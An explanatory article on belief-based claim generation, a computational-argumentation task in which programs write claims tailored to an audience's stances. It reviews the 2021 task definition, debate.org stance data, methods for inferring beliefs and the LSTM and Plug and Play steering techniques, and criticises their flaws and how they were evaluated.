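# Belief-based claim generation: writing claims to fit an audience's stances, and whether they persuade

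## What belief-based claim generation is

Belief-based claim generation is a task in which a computer program receives a controversial topic and a description of an audience's beliefs, and must write a claim that is relevant to the topic and matches those beliefs. Alshomary, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced the task and defined it this way in *Belief-based Generation of Argumentative Claims*. Their field is computational argumentation, the branch of language technology that builds software to find, assess and write arguments.

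The paper's example is a debate about Donald Trump's presidency. A debater who wants to argue against Trump could talk about immigration, health care or taxes. If the debater knows that the listeners are middle-class workers, taxes are the obvious choice. The sample text therefore calls Trump a bad president who hurt the poor and the middle class, with a tax plan that "benefited only rich people who could afford it". For other listeners, the debater would choose another subject while holding the same opinion of Trump.

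The authors wrote this sample themselves, and it assumes that the speaker opposes Trump. But the formal task has only two inputs, the topic and the beliefs, so a program may take either side of the topic as long as its claim fits the beliefs. People who want to persuade usually know which side they are on, and *The Moral Debater* (Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues, 2022) describes a follow-up system that takes the desired side as a separate input.

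### The terms

A claim is a single sentence that asserts something disputable about a topic. An argument adds reasons to it. In lecture slides by Henning Wachsmuth, a co-author of the 2021 paper, the statement that the EU should allow rescue boats in the Mediterranean is a claim, and adding that many refugees will die without them turns it into an argument (Wachsmuth, in *Argument Generation*). By this standard, the text about Trump is already a small argument, since the tax plan serves as a reason for the verdict. Alshomary and colleagues limited the task to claims to keep it simple, and because people build arguments from claims.

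A stance is a position for (pro) or against (con) something. A person holds many stances, and the task depends on the links between them. For example, someone who supports environmental protection probably opposes whaling, for reasons that a program might infer.

"Belief" is the least precise word in "belief-based claim generation". It ordinarily means whatever a person holds to be true or right, and no program has access to that, so researchers need a stand-in. In 2021 they used people's stances on the "big issues", 48 controversial topics on which debate.org users could state their positions in their profiles. These stances don't include the reasons behind them. One opponent of the death penalty may fear the execution of innocent people while another objects to all killing on religious grounds, but both have the same entry in their profile.

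The audience is the person or group that the claim addresses, as described in the program's input. In their 2021 work, Alshomary and colleagues scored their programs partly by how closely the output resembled claims written by debate.org users who had declared their stances. This scoring treats the person with the beliefs as the speaker, although the definition makes that person the listener. The difference is harmless for some purposes, but it matters a good deal when the aim is to change someone's mind. An environmentalist's own claim about whaling is likely to be that it is cruel, which doesn't help a whaler trying to win the environmentalist over.

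### Where the idea came from

The advice to suit an argument to its listeners is much older than computers. *Audience-Aware Argument Generation* (Alshomary, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the 2021 work, cites the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that an argument's content and approach should depend on the beliefs and characteristics of the group it is meant to influence. The more direct source is *Strategic manoeuvring in argumentative discourse* (1999), an article by the argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser. They hold that an arguer planning the next move has to consider the points available for discussion (the "topical potential"), what the listeners are like and what will appeal to them ("audience demand"), and the wording ("presentational devices"). The Trump example follows this scheme closely. Immigration, health care and taxes are the topical potential,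 taxes are chosen to meet audience demand because of the workers' situation, and the blunt phrasing is the presentational device.

The original theory of strategic manoeuvring covered reasonableness as well as persuasion. *Strategic Maneuvering* (van Eemeren and Houtlosser, 2006) later summarised such manoeuvring as the attempt to be persuasive while keeping to the standards of reasonable discussion. When the wish to persuade overrides those standards, the manoeuvring "derails" and the arguer commits a fallacy. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser did not expect constant conflict between the two aims, because they thought that moves a critical audience finds strong will almost always be reasonable too. The definition of belief-based claim generation has no standard of reasonableness, so a claim can be relevant to the topic and match the audience's beliefs, as the definition requires, and still be false.

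One early argument-writing program did build in a check of this kind. *Using Argumentation Strategies in Automated Argument Generation* (Zukerman, McConachy and Korb, 2000) described NAG, the Nice Argument Generator. A "nice" argument is both correct by the system's own standards and persuasive to the person it addresses. NAG contains two Bayesian networks, which are webs of propositions joined by probabilities. The normative network represents what the system treats as true, and the user network represents what the user presumably believes. An operator supplies a proposition to argue for and a target range for the degree of belief in it. NAG then assembles an argument from material that the two networks share and calculates how strongly the argument would support the proposition in each. If the result falls outside the target range in either network, NAG looks for more material and tries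 again until it succeeds or runs out of evidence.

Another early program dealt with preferences. The Generator of Evaluative Arguments, which Carenini and Moore (2001), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of User Tailoring on Evaluative Argument*, tested on people choosing houses, starts from a questionnaire and turns the answers into a formula for how much a given user would value a given house:

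v(e) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ)

Here e is the house and xᵢ is its value on feature i, say the distance to the park. The function vᵢ turns that value into a score between 0 (the worst for this user) and 1 (the best), and the weight wᵢ is how much the feature matters to the user. The weights add up to 1. The program uses these numbers to decide which features to mention, in what order, and with which adjectives. For a user who cares more than twice as much about location as about quality, the text about one house opens with its safe neighbourhood and calls its quality good. For a user with the opposite priorities, the text about the same house opens with its quality, calls it excellent, and adds that the style is Victorian.

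Both programs used a more detailed model of their audience than anything in the 2021 paper, but they could handle only a narrow range of topics. A user can rank the features of a house, but abortion and gun control have no such list of features to rank. Neural networks, which learn to write from large collections of text, removed much of that restriction, and researchers soon used them to contradict a given claim or write counterarguments. This newer work largely dropped the model of the reader. Alshomary and colleagues identified a partial exception in earlier work by one of their co-authors, Wei-Fan Chen, who had worked with others to change the political slant of news headlines between left and right. That method took account of the audience's general political side, but nothing more specific.

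In the same year as the task definition, Alshomary and Wachsmuth published a short opinion article, *Toward Audience-aware Argument Generation*, which Paderborn University lists in the journal *Patterns*. Alshomary and colleagues cited it in 2022 for its main point, that debating software with information about its audience could focus on the beliefs opposing parties share and avoid the ones that divide them. This goal is more specific than persuasion in general, and it requires that the parties share relevant beliefs and that the software can find them.

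Such common ground can also come from moral concerns. Much of the later evidence uses moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph put forward in 2004. According to the theory, people judge controversial questions by five basic concerns, mostly without noticing. Care covers kindness and avoiding harm, and fairness covers justice, rights and equality. Loyalty covers solidarity and self-sacrifice for one's group, authority covers respect for tradition and hierarchy, and purity covers the sense that religion and the human person are sacred. Liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five more evenly, with some tilt towards loyalty, authority and purity. Alshomary concedes in his thesis that five categories drastically simplify what moves people.

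### Four results that are easy to confuse

Researchers who say that a tailored claim "works" may mean any of four things: that someone who sees only the text can tell which stance the program was given, that the claim sounds like something a person with that belief would say, that readers judge it persuasive, or that it changes what readers think about the topic.

Success on one of these counts is weak evidence of success on the others. A program can clearly signal support for abortion by including the words "right" and "choice" in a sentence that no supporter would endorse. Supporters may happily repeat a slogan that they consider a poor argument. They may also give high ratings to an argument for something they already believe, though it can hardly change their opinion. And a message might irritate a reader but still shift their opinion slightly in its direction.

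The difference between being judged persuasive and changing an opinion causes the most trouble, because judgements are much easier to collect. A researcher can show people two texts and ask which is stronger. Carenini and Moore collected such ratings in their experiment on houses, but regarded them as clearly weaker evidence than a change in what people do or think.

To measure whether a message changes opinions, researchers compare people who read it with similar people who did not. They divide the participants at random, so that the groups are alike on average in politics, education and everything else that might affect their answers. One group reads the message, while the control group reads nothing or a text on an unrelated subject. Then everyone states an opinion. If 54 per cent of those who read the message support a policy and 50 per cent of the control group do, the attitude change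 is the difference, 4 percentage points. If participants answer on a scale from 0 to 100, researchers subtract the control group's average from the other group's. Asking only the message's readers, before and after, would be less reliable, because opinions change with the news and some people adjust their answers when they hear the same question twice.

This comparison shows whether the message had an effect, but not whether the tailoring did, because a decent argument may persuade people even if its writer knows nothing about them. To measure the effect of tailoring, the experiment needs another group that reads a generic message, which a person or program wrote to persuade but without information about the recipient. If support in that group is 53 per cent, the generic message achieved 3 of the 4 points and tailoring added 1. The generic message also has to be a good one, because outperforming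 a weak message is little evidence that tailoring works.

Carenini and Moore used the essentials of this design in 2001. Their participants picked four favourite houses from a collection, and a program then generated a new house that should suit each person. Ten randomly assigned people learned only that the house had come on the market, ten read an argument for it fitted to their own preferences, and ten read an argument fitted to an imaginary average buyer who weights every aspect of a house equally. The researchers recorded whether people added the new house to their list and how much they liked it compared with their earlier choices. They measured liking as a z-score, which is the new house's rating minus the person's average rating, divided by the spread of that person's ratings. Someone who gave the four listed houses 8, 7, 7 and 5 and the new one 7 would have a z-score of about 0.2,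 slightly above their own average. This design suits the question better than much later work does. But with ten people in each group, only a large difference would stand out from chance, and an argument written for an imaginary average buyer may not be the best possible generic argument.

In their 2021 study of belief-based claims, Alshomary and colleagues tested whether the claims carry a belief by having software and human annotators try to recover stances from the text. They also wanted to know whether a claim sounds like something a person with that belief would say, but their evidence for this is more indirect. They compared the generated claims with ones the users had written, and they treated the annotators' guesses about a user's stance as a sign of how likely such a person would be to make the claim. They did not have anyone rate the claims for persuasiveness or measure whether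 the claims changed anyone's opinion on a topic. They presented their results as groundwork for later research on audiences.

A year later, Alshomary and two of the three original co-authors, joined by Roxanne El Baff, wrote that the earlier study had left the importance of encoding beliefs "ultimately unclear" because it had not assessed the texts' effect on an audience. In the new study, they asked small groups of liberals and conservatives to rank arguments by effectiveness. This tested how persuasive people judged the arguments to be, without measuring whether anyone changed their mind.

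## Describing an audience by its stances on big issues

To write for an audience, a program needs some record of what the audience believes. Alshomary and colleagues took theirs from debate.org, a now-closed website where members of the public debated topics they chose. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation*, had collected 78,376 of its debates from 2007 to 2017, along with information on 45,348 users. In each debate, two users took opposite sides of a proposition such as "preschool is a waste of time" and exchanged arguments, usually over three or more rounds. Other users commented and voted on who had argued better.

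Users could also fill in a profile with their age, gender, income, education, religion and politics, although most of the demographic entries are empty (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024, *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*). The site's editors chose the profile's 48 big issues, including abortion, the death penalty and affirmative action. Users could answer each one with pro, con, no opinion, undecided or "not saying" (Durmus and Cardie, 2019, *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*).

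These records are useful because they contain both a person's stances and that person's own arguments on other subjects. Alshomary and colleagues kept the users who had written at least three arguments and taken a side on at least one big issue. That left 51,470 claims on 27,419 topics by 5,189 users, or about ten claims per user and two per topic. They set aside a tenth of the topics for testing, so the programs had to write about topics that were not in the training data. But all 5,189 users have claims in the training data, so the test gives little information about how well the programs would write for people who aren't in that data.

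The website stored whole arguments, but the task needs single claims. The researchers used existing software to score how likely each sentence of an argument was to be a claim, and kept the highest-scoring one. Two annotators then checked 100 of the results, and both accepted 81 as claims on the topic. Their agreement was only 0.3 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can be low even when both annotators accept most sentences, because two people who accept nearly everything will often agree by chance. The figures imply that the annotators disagreed about roughly 15 sentences and both rejected about 4, so most of the doubt was over what counts as a claim.

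If the sample is typical, nearly 10,000 of the 51,470 "claims" are doubtful. One of the two programs was trained on these sentences, and Alshomary and colleagues expected the errors to harm that program most. But the researchers also scored both programs against these sentences. A program could write a good claim and still get a lower score because the software had picked a stray remark from the user's argument as the right answer.

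### A person as a row of digits

The researchers' formula represents a user as a vector, here simply a row of digits with one place for each big issue. One of the two programs receives this row as an extra input. A 1 stands for pro, and the other available digit is 0. With four issues instead of 48, two invented users might look like this:

| User | Abortion | Death penalty | Gay marriage | Environmental protection | Vector |
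|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | pro | con | pro | not stated | 1 0 1 0 |
| Ben | pro | not stated | pro | con | 1 0 1 0 |

Anna opposes the death penalty and Ben opposes environmental protection, but their vectors are identical. Each issue gets one digit with two possible values, which can't distinguish between at least three cases: for, against and not stated. The problem could be severe in this dataset, since a single stance was enough to pass the filter. Someone who declared support for gay marriage and skipped everything else would get a 1 and 47 zeros, the same as someone who supports gay marriage and opposes the other 47 things.

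The program may not have worked this way. Elsewhere in the paper, Alshomary and colleagues call the vector "one-hot", which normally means that each possible answer has its own place, and they don't explain how they coded an unstated stance. The README file they published with their code only identifies the paper and links to the data.

Durmus and Cardie had already used a safer encoding on the same profiles. They gave each issue four digits, one each for pro, con, no opinion and undecided, so support is 1 0 0 0 and opposition is 0 1 0 0. The full vector has 192 digits. They excluded anyone who answered "not saying" on any issue, which avoids the ambiguity but discards many people.

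Durmus and Cardie trained a program to predict from stances coded this way whether a user identified as conservative or liberal. It was right for 92.43 per cent of users, against 57.70 per cent for always guessing "conservative". For predicting whether a user was Christian or atheist, the corresponding figures were 82.81 and 52.70 per cent. So people did not fill in their profiles at random, but the result also suggests that much of the information in the 48 answers is about a user's position on the left–right scale. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) combines the stances with declared ideology to estimate political orientation. A program that learned only this from the stances would write for liberals or conservatives in general, which is much coarser than fitting claims to an audience's particular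 stances.

### What a list of stances leaves out

The most serious omission from a list of someone's stances is their reasons, because a claim can fit the stance and still appeal to a reason the person doesn't hold. Elbouanani and colleagues give the example of two people who oppose the same tax increase. The one on the left thinks it burdens workers, and the one on the right thinks the state is overreaching. A claim about struggling workers would suit the first person but might not persuade the second.

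The entries also leave out how strongly a user holds each stance. A user who leans slightly against gun control gets the same entry as a lifelong campaigner, though the two are unlikely to respond alike. In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017) measured people's beliefs before showing them arguments and found that neutral readers changed their beliefs more than entrenched ones. Researchers can collect this information by asking for it. For example, the *Dataset of Nuanced Assertions on Controversial Issues (NAoCI dataset)* has about 70,000 judgments of how strongly people support or oppose particular assertions on sixteen issues.

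The stances also don't show what a person cares about most. The program that Carenini and Moore tested on house buyers used weights to represent this, but debate.org profiles have none. If a topic touches both the economy and the environment, and the user has a stance on each, a program that relies on these profiles has no basis for choosing between them.

Describing a group by its stances adds another difficulty. The task definition allows an audience of many people, but each audience in the 2021 data is one user. Suppose three people consider gun control, a minimum wage and drug legalisation, and each supports a different two of the three. Each proposal then has a two-to-one majority, so combining their stances by majority gives the vector 1 1 1, a set of beliefs that no member holds. Recording the share of supporters for each issue would show the disagreement, but not which beliefs the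 same person holds together.

### How often a stance bears on the topic

Even a perfect record of stances is useless for a topic that has nothing to do with them. Alshomary and colleagues came across this problem while preparing their human evaluation. They took the 200 most frequent topics in the test data and the 10 most frequent big issues, and two of them rated how closely each topic was related to each issue:

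| Level | Relation | Example | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Topic and issue are the same | Legalising gay marriage; gay marriage | 0.7% |
| 3 | A stance on one likely affects the other | Killing domestic abusers; death penalty | 0.8% |
| 2 | A stance on one may affect the other | Morality; abortion | 1.1% |
| 1 | Unrelated | Whether aliens exist; abortion | 97.4% |

Because 97.4 per cent of the topic-issue pairs are unrelated, there were few cases to test, which the paper treats as a limitation of its evaluation. It is also a limitation of describing an audience by its stances. The 200 topics and 10 issues make 2,000 pairs, of which only about 52 are related. In about 14 of those, the topic is the big issue itself, so the stance only shows which side the person is on. In only the other 38 or so could the program do its intended task of using a belief about one thing to write about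 another.

The share of topics that stances can inform is larger than the share of related pairs, because a topic needs only one relevant issue. But even if all 52 related pairs involved different topics, 148 of the 200 topics would have no connection to any of the ten issues. The other 38 big issues would presumably connect to some of these topics. They help only when the user has stated a stance on a relevant one, though, and the filter guaranteed just one stance per person. So for a large share of debate.org topics, a program conditioned on stances receives no relevant beliefs, and the ones it does receive may pull the claim off the subject.

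### Guessing the stances that people did not state

One remedy would be to infer the missing beliefs from the stated ones. Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024), in *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, tried this with debate.org records, using the sides people took in debates and votes rather than the stances on their profiles. They turned each vote into a sentence such as "I agree with the following: Abortion is morally justified". They then trained a language model to convert each sentence into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that acts as a position in a space, so that beliefs often held by the same people lie close together.

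The training examples are sets of three beliefs. If supporters of abortion often support same-sex marriage as well, the first belief may serve as the anchor *a* and the second as the positive example *p*. The negative example *n* is either the opposite of the anchor or a belief common among people who hold that opposite. Training reduces the quantity

L = max(‖sₐ − sₚ‖ − ‖sₐ − sₙ‖ + 5, 0)

where each s is the position of a belief and the double bars measure distance. The quantity reaches zero once the negative example is at least 5 units farther from the anchor than the positive one. A person's position is the average of the positions of all their known beliefs. To predict the person's side in a new debate, the method places "I agree" and "I disagree" in the same space and picks whichever is nearer.

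This gave the right answer 59 per cent of the time. Random guessing achieves 50 per cent, and always choosing the more common side achieves 53. Predictions improved for users with longer voting records, and they were better on religion and philosophy than on sports and games. Lee and colleagues also found a useful sign of when to trust a prediction, which they call relative dissonance:

d* = (d_max − d_min) / d_min

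Here d_min is the distance from the person to the nearer of the two options, and d_max is the distance to the farther one. If the options are 10 and 11 units away, d* is 0.1 and the prediction is little better than chance. If they are 10 and 25 units away, d* is 1.5, and people in the data almost always chose the nearer option. A claim generator could therefore use an inferred stance only when d* is high. Judging by the overall accuracy, d* would rarely be high, but a generator that used every inferred stance would write for the wrong belief in about four cases out of ten.

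Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, tried a simpler method on the same website's records. They gave nine language models a user's older statements, demographic details, both or neither, and asked whether the user would agree with a newer statement. The scores below are macro F1 percentages, averaged across the models. Macro F1 weighs "agree" and "disagree" equally, so a model gains nothing by always giving the more common answer. Random guessing scores about 50.

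| Subject | No information | Demographics | Earlier stances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
| Politics | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Religion | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
| Sports | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |

Demographics seem to do surprisingly well here, but the label is misleading because the details given to the models included political and religious ideology. A model could be told that a user was an agnostic libertarian before predicting the user's view of God, and that description is much closer to a stated belief than to an age or an income. The earlier stances could concern anything from euthanasia to the value of bishops in chess. Longer lists of these stances didn't reliably help, and most models did worse with more than 50 statements.

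These were small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the best of them scored 63.5 with both kinds of information. Larger models may do better. Malone and colleagues had no human scores for comparison, but Rescala and colleagues did in 2024. They asked four older models, including GPT-4, which side debate.org voters had favoured on abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment before reading a debate. With "tie" as a third answer, random guessing would be right a third of the time. The models were right in 41 to 43 per cent of cases and paid human annotators in about 40. A conventional classifier reached 58.25 per cent, so voters' beliefs were more predictable than the results from the language models and annotators suggested. However, the classifier had learned from other voters' answers, and its inputs included voters' stances on big issues.

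Survey researchers face a similar problem when respondents skip questions. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (*Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, 2026) evaluated more than 5 million answers that programs had filled in for four opinion surveys. They found that the usual measures of predictive accuracy do not reliably show whether the completed data keep the overall structure of the original. This matters most when the audience is a group, because a program might guess many individual answers correctly and still make the group look more united than it is.

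Better prediction would also not always give a program an argument to use. A claim has to connect the topic to something the listener believes, and two beliefs can be correlated without such a connection. For example, Lee and colleagues mention the known association between being liberal and drinking lattes. A program could use it to guess what a liberal orders, but liberal principles give no reason to drink lattes.

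### Demographics, moral values and written reasons

Demographic facts are easier to obtain than stances, but language models are poor at inferring opinions from them. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), models answered survey questions as members of particular demographic groups. For most groups and prompt wordings, the answers from two fairly large models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27b, were no closer to the group's real opinions than random answers, and were sometimes farther away. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) covers labelling texts as people would, and adding demographic details seldom helped there either. In one comparison, adding gender to the instructions raised a Llama model's agreement with human labels from a kappa of 0.347 to 0.350.

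Moral values are a more promising alternative, and Alshomary used both stances and moral foundations to describe audiences in his doctoral work. If a listener is known to care about loyalty, a program can appeal to loyalty even on topics far from the 48 big issues. Moral values are less precise than stances, though, because two people who both value loyalty may be loyal to opposing causes.

A person's own writing could show the reasons behind their stances, which a list of stances or values leaves out. For example, an opponent of the death penalty who has written about wrongful convictions has shown which consideration matters to them. Every user in the 2021 data had written at least three arguments, but Alshomary and colleagues described the users to their programs by stances alone. Writing on other subjects can also be informative. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*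 (2026), two language models reliably identified the political alignment of debate.org and Reddit users, including from discussions that were not explicitly political. But political alignment doesn't include a person's reasons, which can be read directly only where the person has given them. Stances are easier to collect, because nearly anyone can tick "con" on the death penalty, but most people have never written down why they oppose it.

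## How stances are encoded in the generated text

Researchers call it conditioning when a program's output depends on an extra input, here the audience's stances, as well as on the topic. Alshomary and colleagues built two programs that did this. The first learned from debate.org users' claims how stances relate to wording. The second turned stances into lists of words and pushed an existing language model towards those words. Today's language models write far better than either program, but much of what went wrong in 2021 had little to do with writing quality.

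### A network that learns the link from examples

The first program is a sequence-to-sequence model, which takes in the topic as a string of words and produces the claim as another. Its two halves, an encoder and a decoder, are both LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a type of neural network that handles text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it as a list of numbers. The encoder reads the topic, and the decoder starts from the encoder's final memory and writes the claim.

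The stances reach the decoder separately. A small extra layer first converts the user's row of digits, U, into a new list of numbers, V:

V = σ(W_U · U)

W_U is a grid of weights that the program learns in training, and σ is a function, usually the sigmoid, that converts each result to a number between 0 and 1. V has 16 numbers and there is one digit for each of the 48 big issues, so W_U holds 16 × 48 = 768 weights.

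Each issue has its own column of 16 weights, and W_U · U adds up the columns of the issues marked 1. For example, if the first weight is 0.8 for abortion and −0.3 for gay marriage (both numbers are invented), a user with a 1 on only these two issues gets a sum of 0.5, which the sigmoid turns into about 0.62. Because issues marked 0 add nothing, the program can learn how supporters of the death penalty tend to write, but it has no weights for what opponents have in common. A user who supports none of the 48 issues gets 0.5 for all 16 values, whatever they oppose.

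The way V enters the decoder comes from work on chatbots. Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, wanted to stop chatbots from contradicting themselves. One that had learned from Twitter conversations claimed to live in Los Angeles, Madrid and England within three questions. Their remedy was to give each speaker a list of numbers, v, and feed it to the decoder at every word:

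i, f, o = σ(W · (hₜ₋₁, eₜ, v))

l = tanh(W · (hₜ₋₁, eₜ, v))

cₜ = f · cₜ₋₁ + i · l

hₜ = o · tanh(cₜ)

Here hₜ₋₁ is the decoder's output at the previous step, eₜ represents the current word, c is the memory, and i, f, o and l each use their own part of the weights W. f sets how much of the old memory to keep, i sets how much of the new content l to add, and o sets how much of the result to include in the output hₜ, which the decoder uses to pick the next word. Alshomary and colleagues replace v with V, which is used at every step, so the stances can influence the whole claim.

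Li and colleagues' program learned a separate v for each speaker from that person's conversations, so it had no v for anyone whose conversations it had not seen. The 2021 program computes V from stances, so it can write for anyone who has stated some. But two people with the same digits always get the same V, however differently they argue.

A bigger problem is the lack of data. Li and colleagues trained on 24.7 million short exchanges by 74,003 Twitter users, or more than 300 per user. Alshomary and colleagues had about eight training claims per user, and most topics came up only once or twice. To learn that environmentalists call whaling cruel, a network needs examples that connect a stance with a topic, and these are rare on debate.org. Unsurprisingly, the claims were only marginally closer to the users' own than those the same network generated without stances.

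The network also treats the audience as the speaker. Li and colleagues had kept the two roles apart. They built a second model that combined the speaker's numbers, vᵢ, with those of the person addressed, vⱼ:

Vᵢⱼ = tanh(W₁ · vᵢ + W₂ · vⱼ)

Li and colleagues used scripts from two television comedies, *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, to train the model that represents both speaker and listener, because their Twitter data identified only the person replying. In *Friends*, Ross talks differently to his sister Monica than to Rachel, his on-and-off girlfriend, and a model with a set of numbers for each person in the conversation can learn that difference. Alshomary and colleagues followed the simpler model, which represents only the speaker. Li and colleagues warned that the speaker-and-listener model needs data in which each speaker talks to many different people, and their own scripts had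 only 13 main characters.

### Turning stances into word lists

The second program handles the writing and the beliefs separately. For the writing, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on about 400,000 arguments from the collection behind args.me, a search engine for arguments. This taught the model to write argumentative text but used no information about audiences. The topic serves as the prompt, the opening words that the model continues. If the topic is a question such as "is abortion wrong?", the program uses only the noun phrase, "abortion".

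The program encodes beliefs as bags of words, unordered lists that each represent a stance. Each big issue has two lists, one for supporters and one for opponents. To build the lists for an issue, the researchers searched args.me for it, separated the pro and con arguments among the top 60 results, and drew 100 random arguments from the same collection. They scored each word by how much more typical it was of the pro (or con) arguments than of the random ones.

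The score is a likelihood ratio, which Chin-Yew Lin and Eduard Hovy had used in 2000 to find the characteristic words of a topic. It measures how badly the word counts fit the assumption that a word is equally common in both sets of texts. In its standard form it is

2 Σ O · ln(O / E)

where O is a count that someone observed and E is the count to expect if the word were equally common in both. Suppose "choice" occurs 30 times in 10,000 words of arguments for abortion and 5 times in 10,000 words of random arguments (again, invented numbers). Equal use would put 17.5 in each, so the score is 2 × (30 ln(30/17.5) + 5 ln(5/17.5)), or about 20. The full sum also has terms for all the other words in the texts, but they hardly change the result. A word that occurs 18 times in one set and 12 in the other scores only about 1.

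The researchers dropped every word that scored below 10. If a word was left on both the pro and the con list, they removed it from the side that used it less often. They then kept the 25 highest-scoring words on each list. A user's own bag of words is the union of the lists that match their stances:

U_bow = W₁ ∪ W₂ ∪ … ∪ Wₙ

where Wᵢ is the pro list for issue i if the user is for it and the con list if the user is against it.

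The way this procedure selects words is flawed. Its score compares each side with random arguments on other subjects, so it finds words typical of the issue. "Fetus" would score highly in arguments both for and against abortion. The rule for shared words then assigns it to whichever side used it more, even if the difference is one occurrence. Comparing the pro arguments directly with the con arguments would have been a better way to find words that separate the two.

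### Steering the model as it writes

To bring the listed words into the text, the program uses a method that Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, devised to control a language model without retraining it. They start from the relation

p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)

in which x is a text and a is the attribute it should have. The language model already supplies p(x), the probability of the text. A small add-on supplies p(a|x), which is higher the more the text shows the attribute. Anyone can swap in a new attribute by changing the add-on, and when the attribute is a bag of words, the add-on needs no training at all.

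The steering happens while the model writes. At each step, GPT-2 consults a stored history, H, which consists of numbers it has computed from the text so far. The method changes those numbers slightly before the next word comes out:

1. The model computes a probability for every possible next word.
2. The program adds up the probabilities of the listed words and takes the logarithm: log p(a|x) = log(Σ p(wᵢ)).
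3. It works out which small change to the history, ΔH, would raise this quantity fastest, and moves in that direction: ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ. Here g is the gradient of log p(a|H + ΔH), the direction of steepest increase, α is the size of the step, and γ controls how far the program evens out large and small gradients. Dathathri and colleagues usually repeated this 3 to 10 times per word.
4. The model computes new probabilities from H + ΔH, and the program draws the next word from them.

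On its own, this would soon reduce the text to a string of listed words. To prevent that, Dathathri and colleagues also penalise changes in step 3 that move the predictions far from the original ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In step 4 they blend the new probabilities p̃ with the original ones p, making each word's final probability proportional to p̃^g · p^(1−g), where this g is set between 0.8 and 0.95.

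Alshomary and colleagues describe the quantity in step 2 as the "sum of the log likelihood" of the listed words, but in the original Plug and Play formula it is the logarithm of the sum of their probabilities. If two listed words have probabilities of 0.04 and 0.0001, doubling the first probability raises the total under the original formula by 0.69, while doubling the second raises it by 0.002. The method therefore mostly promotes listed words that already fit the sentence. With a sum of logarithms, doubling either probability would raise the total by 0.69, so the method would promote words that make no sense at that point just as strongly. The 2021 program used the published Plug and Play code, so it presumably followed the original formula.

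In the paper's example, the topic is whaling, and the user supports environmental protection, opposes torture and is "pro" global warming, which presumably means taking it seriously. The program joins the lists for these three stances and gives the model the opening "Whaling is a". Without any change to its history, the model continues with "sport", but with the change it continues with "cruel".

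A small example with invented starting numbers shows how this can happen. The model's vocabulary has only four words, with the probabilities in the second column, and "cruel" and "harmful" are on the user's list. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out the history and the penalty in step 3, and applies one step of size 2 directly to the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. The listed words have a combined probability of S = 0.15. The score of a listed word with probability p rises by 2p(1/S − 1), and the score of any other word falls by 2p.

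| Next word | Before | After the step | After blending (g = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sport | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| tradition | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| cruel (listed) | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| harmful (listed) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

"Cruel" is now the most likely word, although the program may still pick "sport". "Cruel" gains more probability than "harmful" because it fit the sentence better to begin with.

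In the real method, changing the history also affects words that are on no list. When Dathathri and colleagues steered one text towards science, it mentioned a "question" and "philosophers" before it reached its first listed word, "laws". So "cruel" may not have been on any of the whaling user's lists; the paper doesn't say. This side effect is a strength of the method. Annotators found 47.8 per cent of its texts on topic, against 35.7 per cent when Dathathri and colleagues simply raised the probabilities of the listed words.

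The main test used seven broad topics, such as science, religion and the military. Annotators judged 11.1 per cent of the ordinary GPT-2 texts to be on the desired topic and 46.9 per cent of the steered ones, while fluency fell only from 3.60 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. But steering a text towards a topic is much easier than steering it towards a belief. A text full of words like "orbit" and "rocket" is almost certainly about space, but one full of words like "fetus" and "mother" could be on either side of the abortion debate.

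### Where the word lists fail

Some of the lists contained words that didn't fit the stance they were meant to represent. In Alshomary's thesis, the words from arguments for abortion include "option" and "right", but also "goes", "homemade", "murder" and "illegal". "Murder" probably got in because supporters of abortion mention the accusation in order to reject it. When two of the researchers checked the lists for ten issues, fewer than half the words clearly suited the stance. The unsuitable words led the program to write, for a user who opposed abortion, that it should be legal because "it's the woman's body". With only the suitable words left on the list, the program called abortion murder instead.

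This failure is the easiest to fix. The two lists of 25 words for each of 48 issues contain at most 2,400 words, which a few people could check by hand.

Even if the lists were clean, opponents in a debate would still use the same vocabulary. "Abortion is murder" and "abortion is not murder" both contain the word "murder", and a bag of words can't represent the negation. It also can't represent whose view a sentence expresses. For another opponent of abortion, the program wrote that abortion rights groups consider abortion "a fundamental human right". That sentence only reports what others think, and most annotators couldn't tell from it which side the user was on.

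The program also joins the lists for all of a user's stances before it considers the topic, so irrelevant lists steer the text too. Someone with a stance on every issue could have up to 1,200 words influencing every sentence. When the topic was whether murder should be legal, the program's text for a supporter of the death penalty argued that abortion is "killing a baby". The vocabulary of the abortion debate fits easily after the word "murder", and the steering pushed the text further towards it. Dathathri and colleagues had steered texts about potatoes towards religion, often to comic effect. They counted this as a success because their aim was control, but a debater needs claims that stay on the subject. Using only the lists for related issues would help, but most debate.org topics have no related issue among the common ones.

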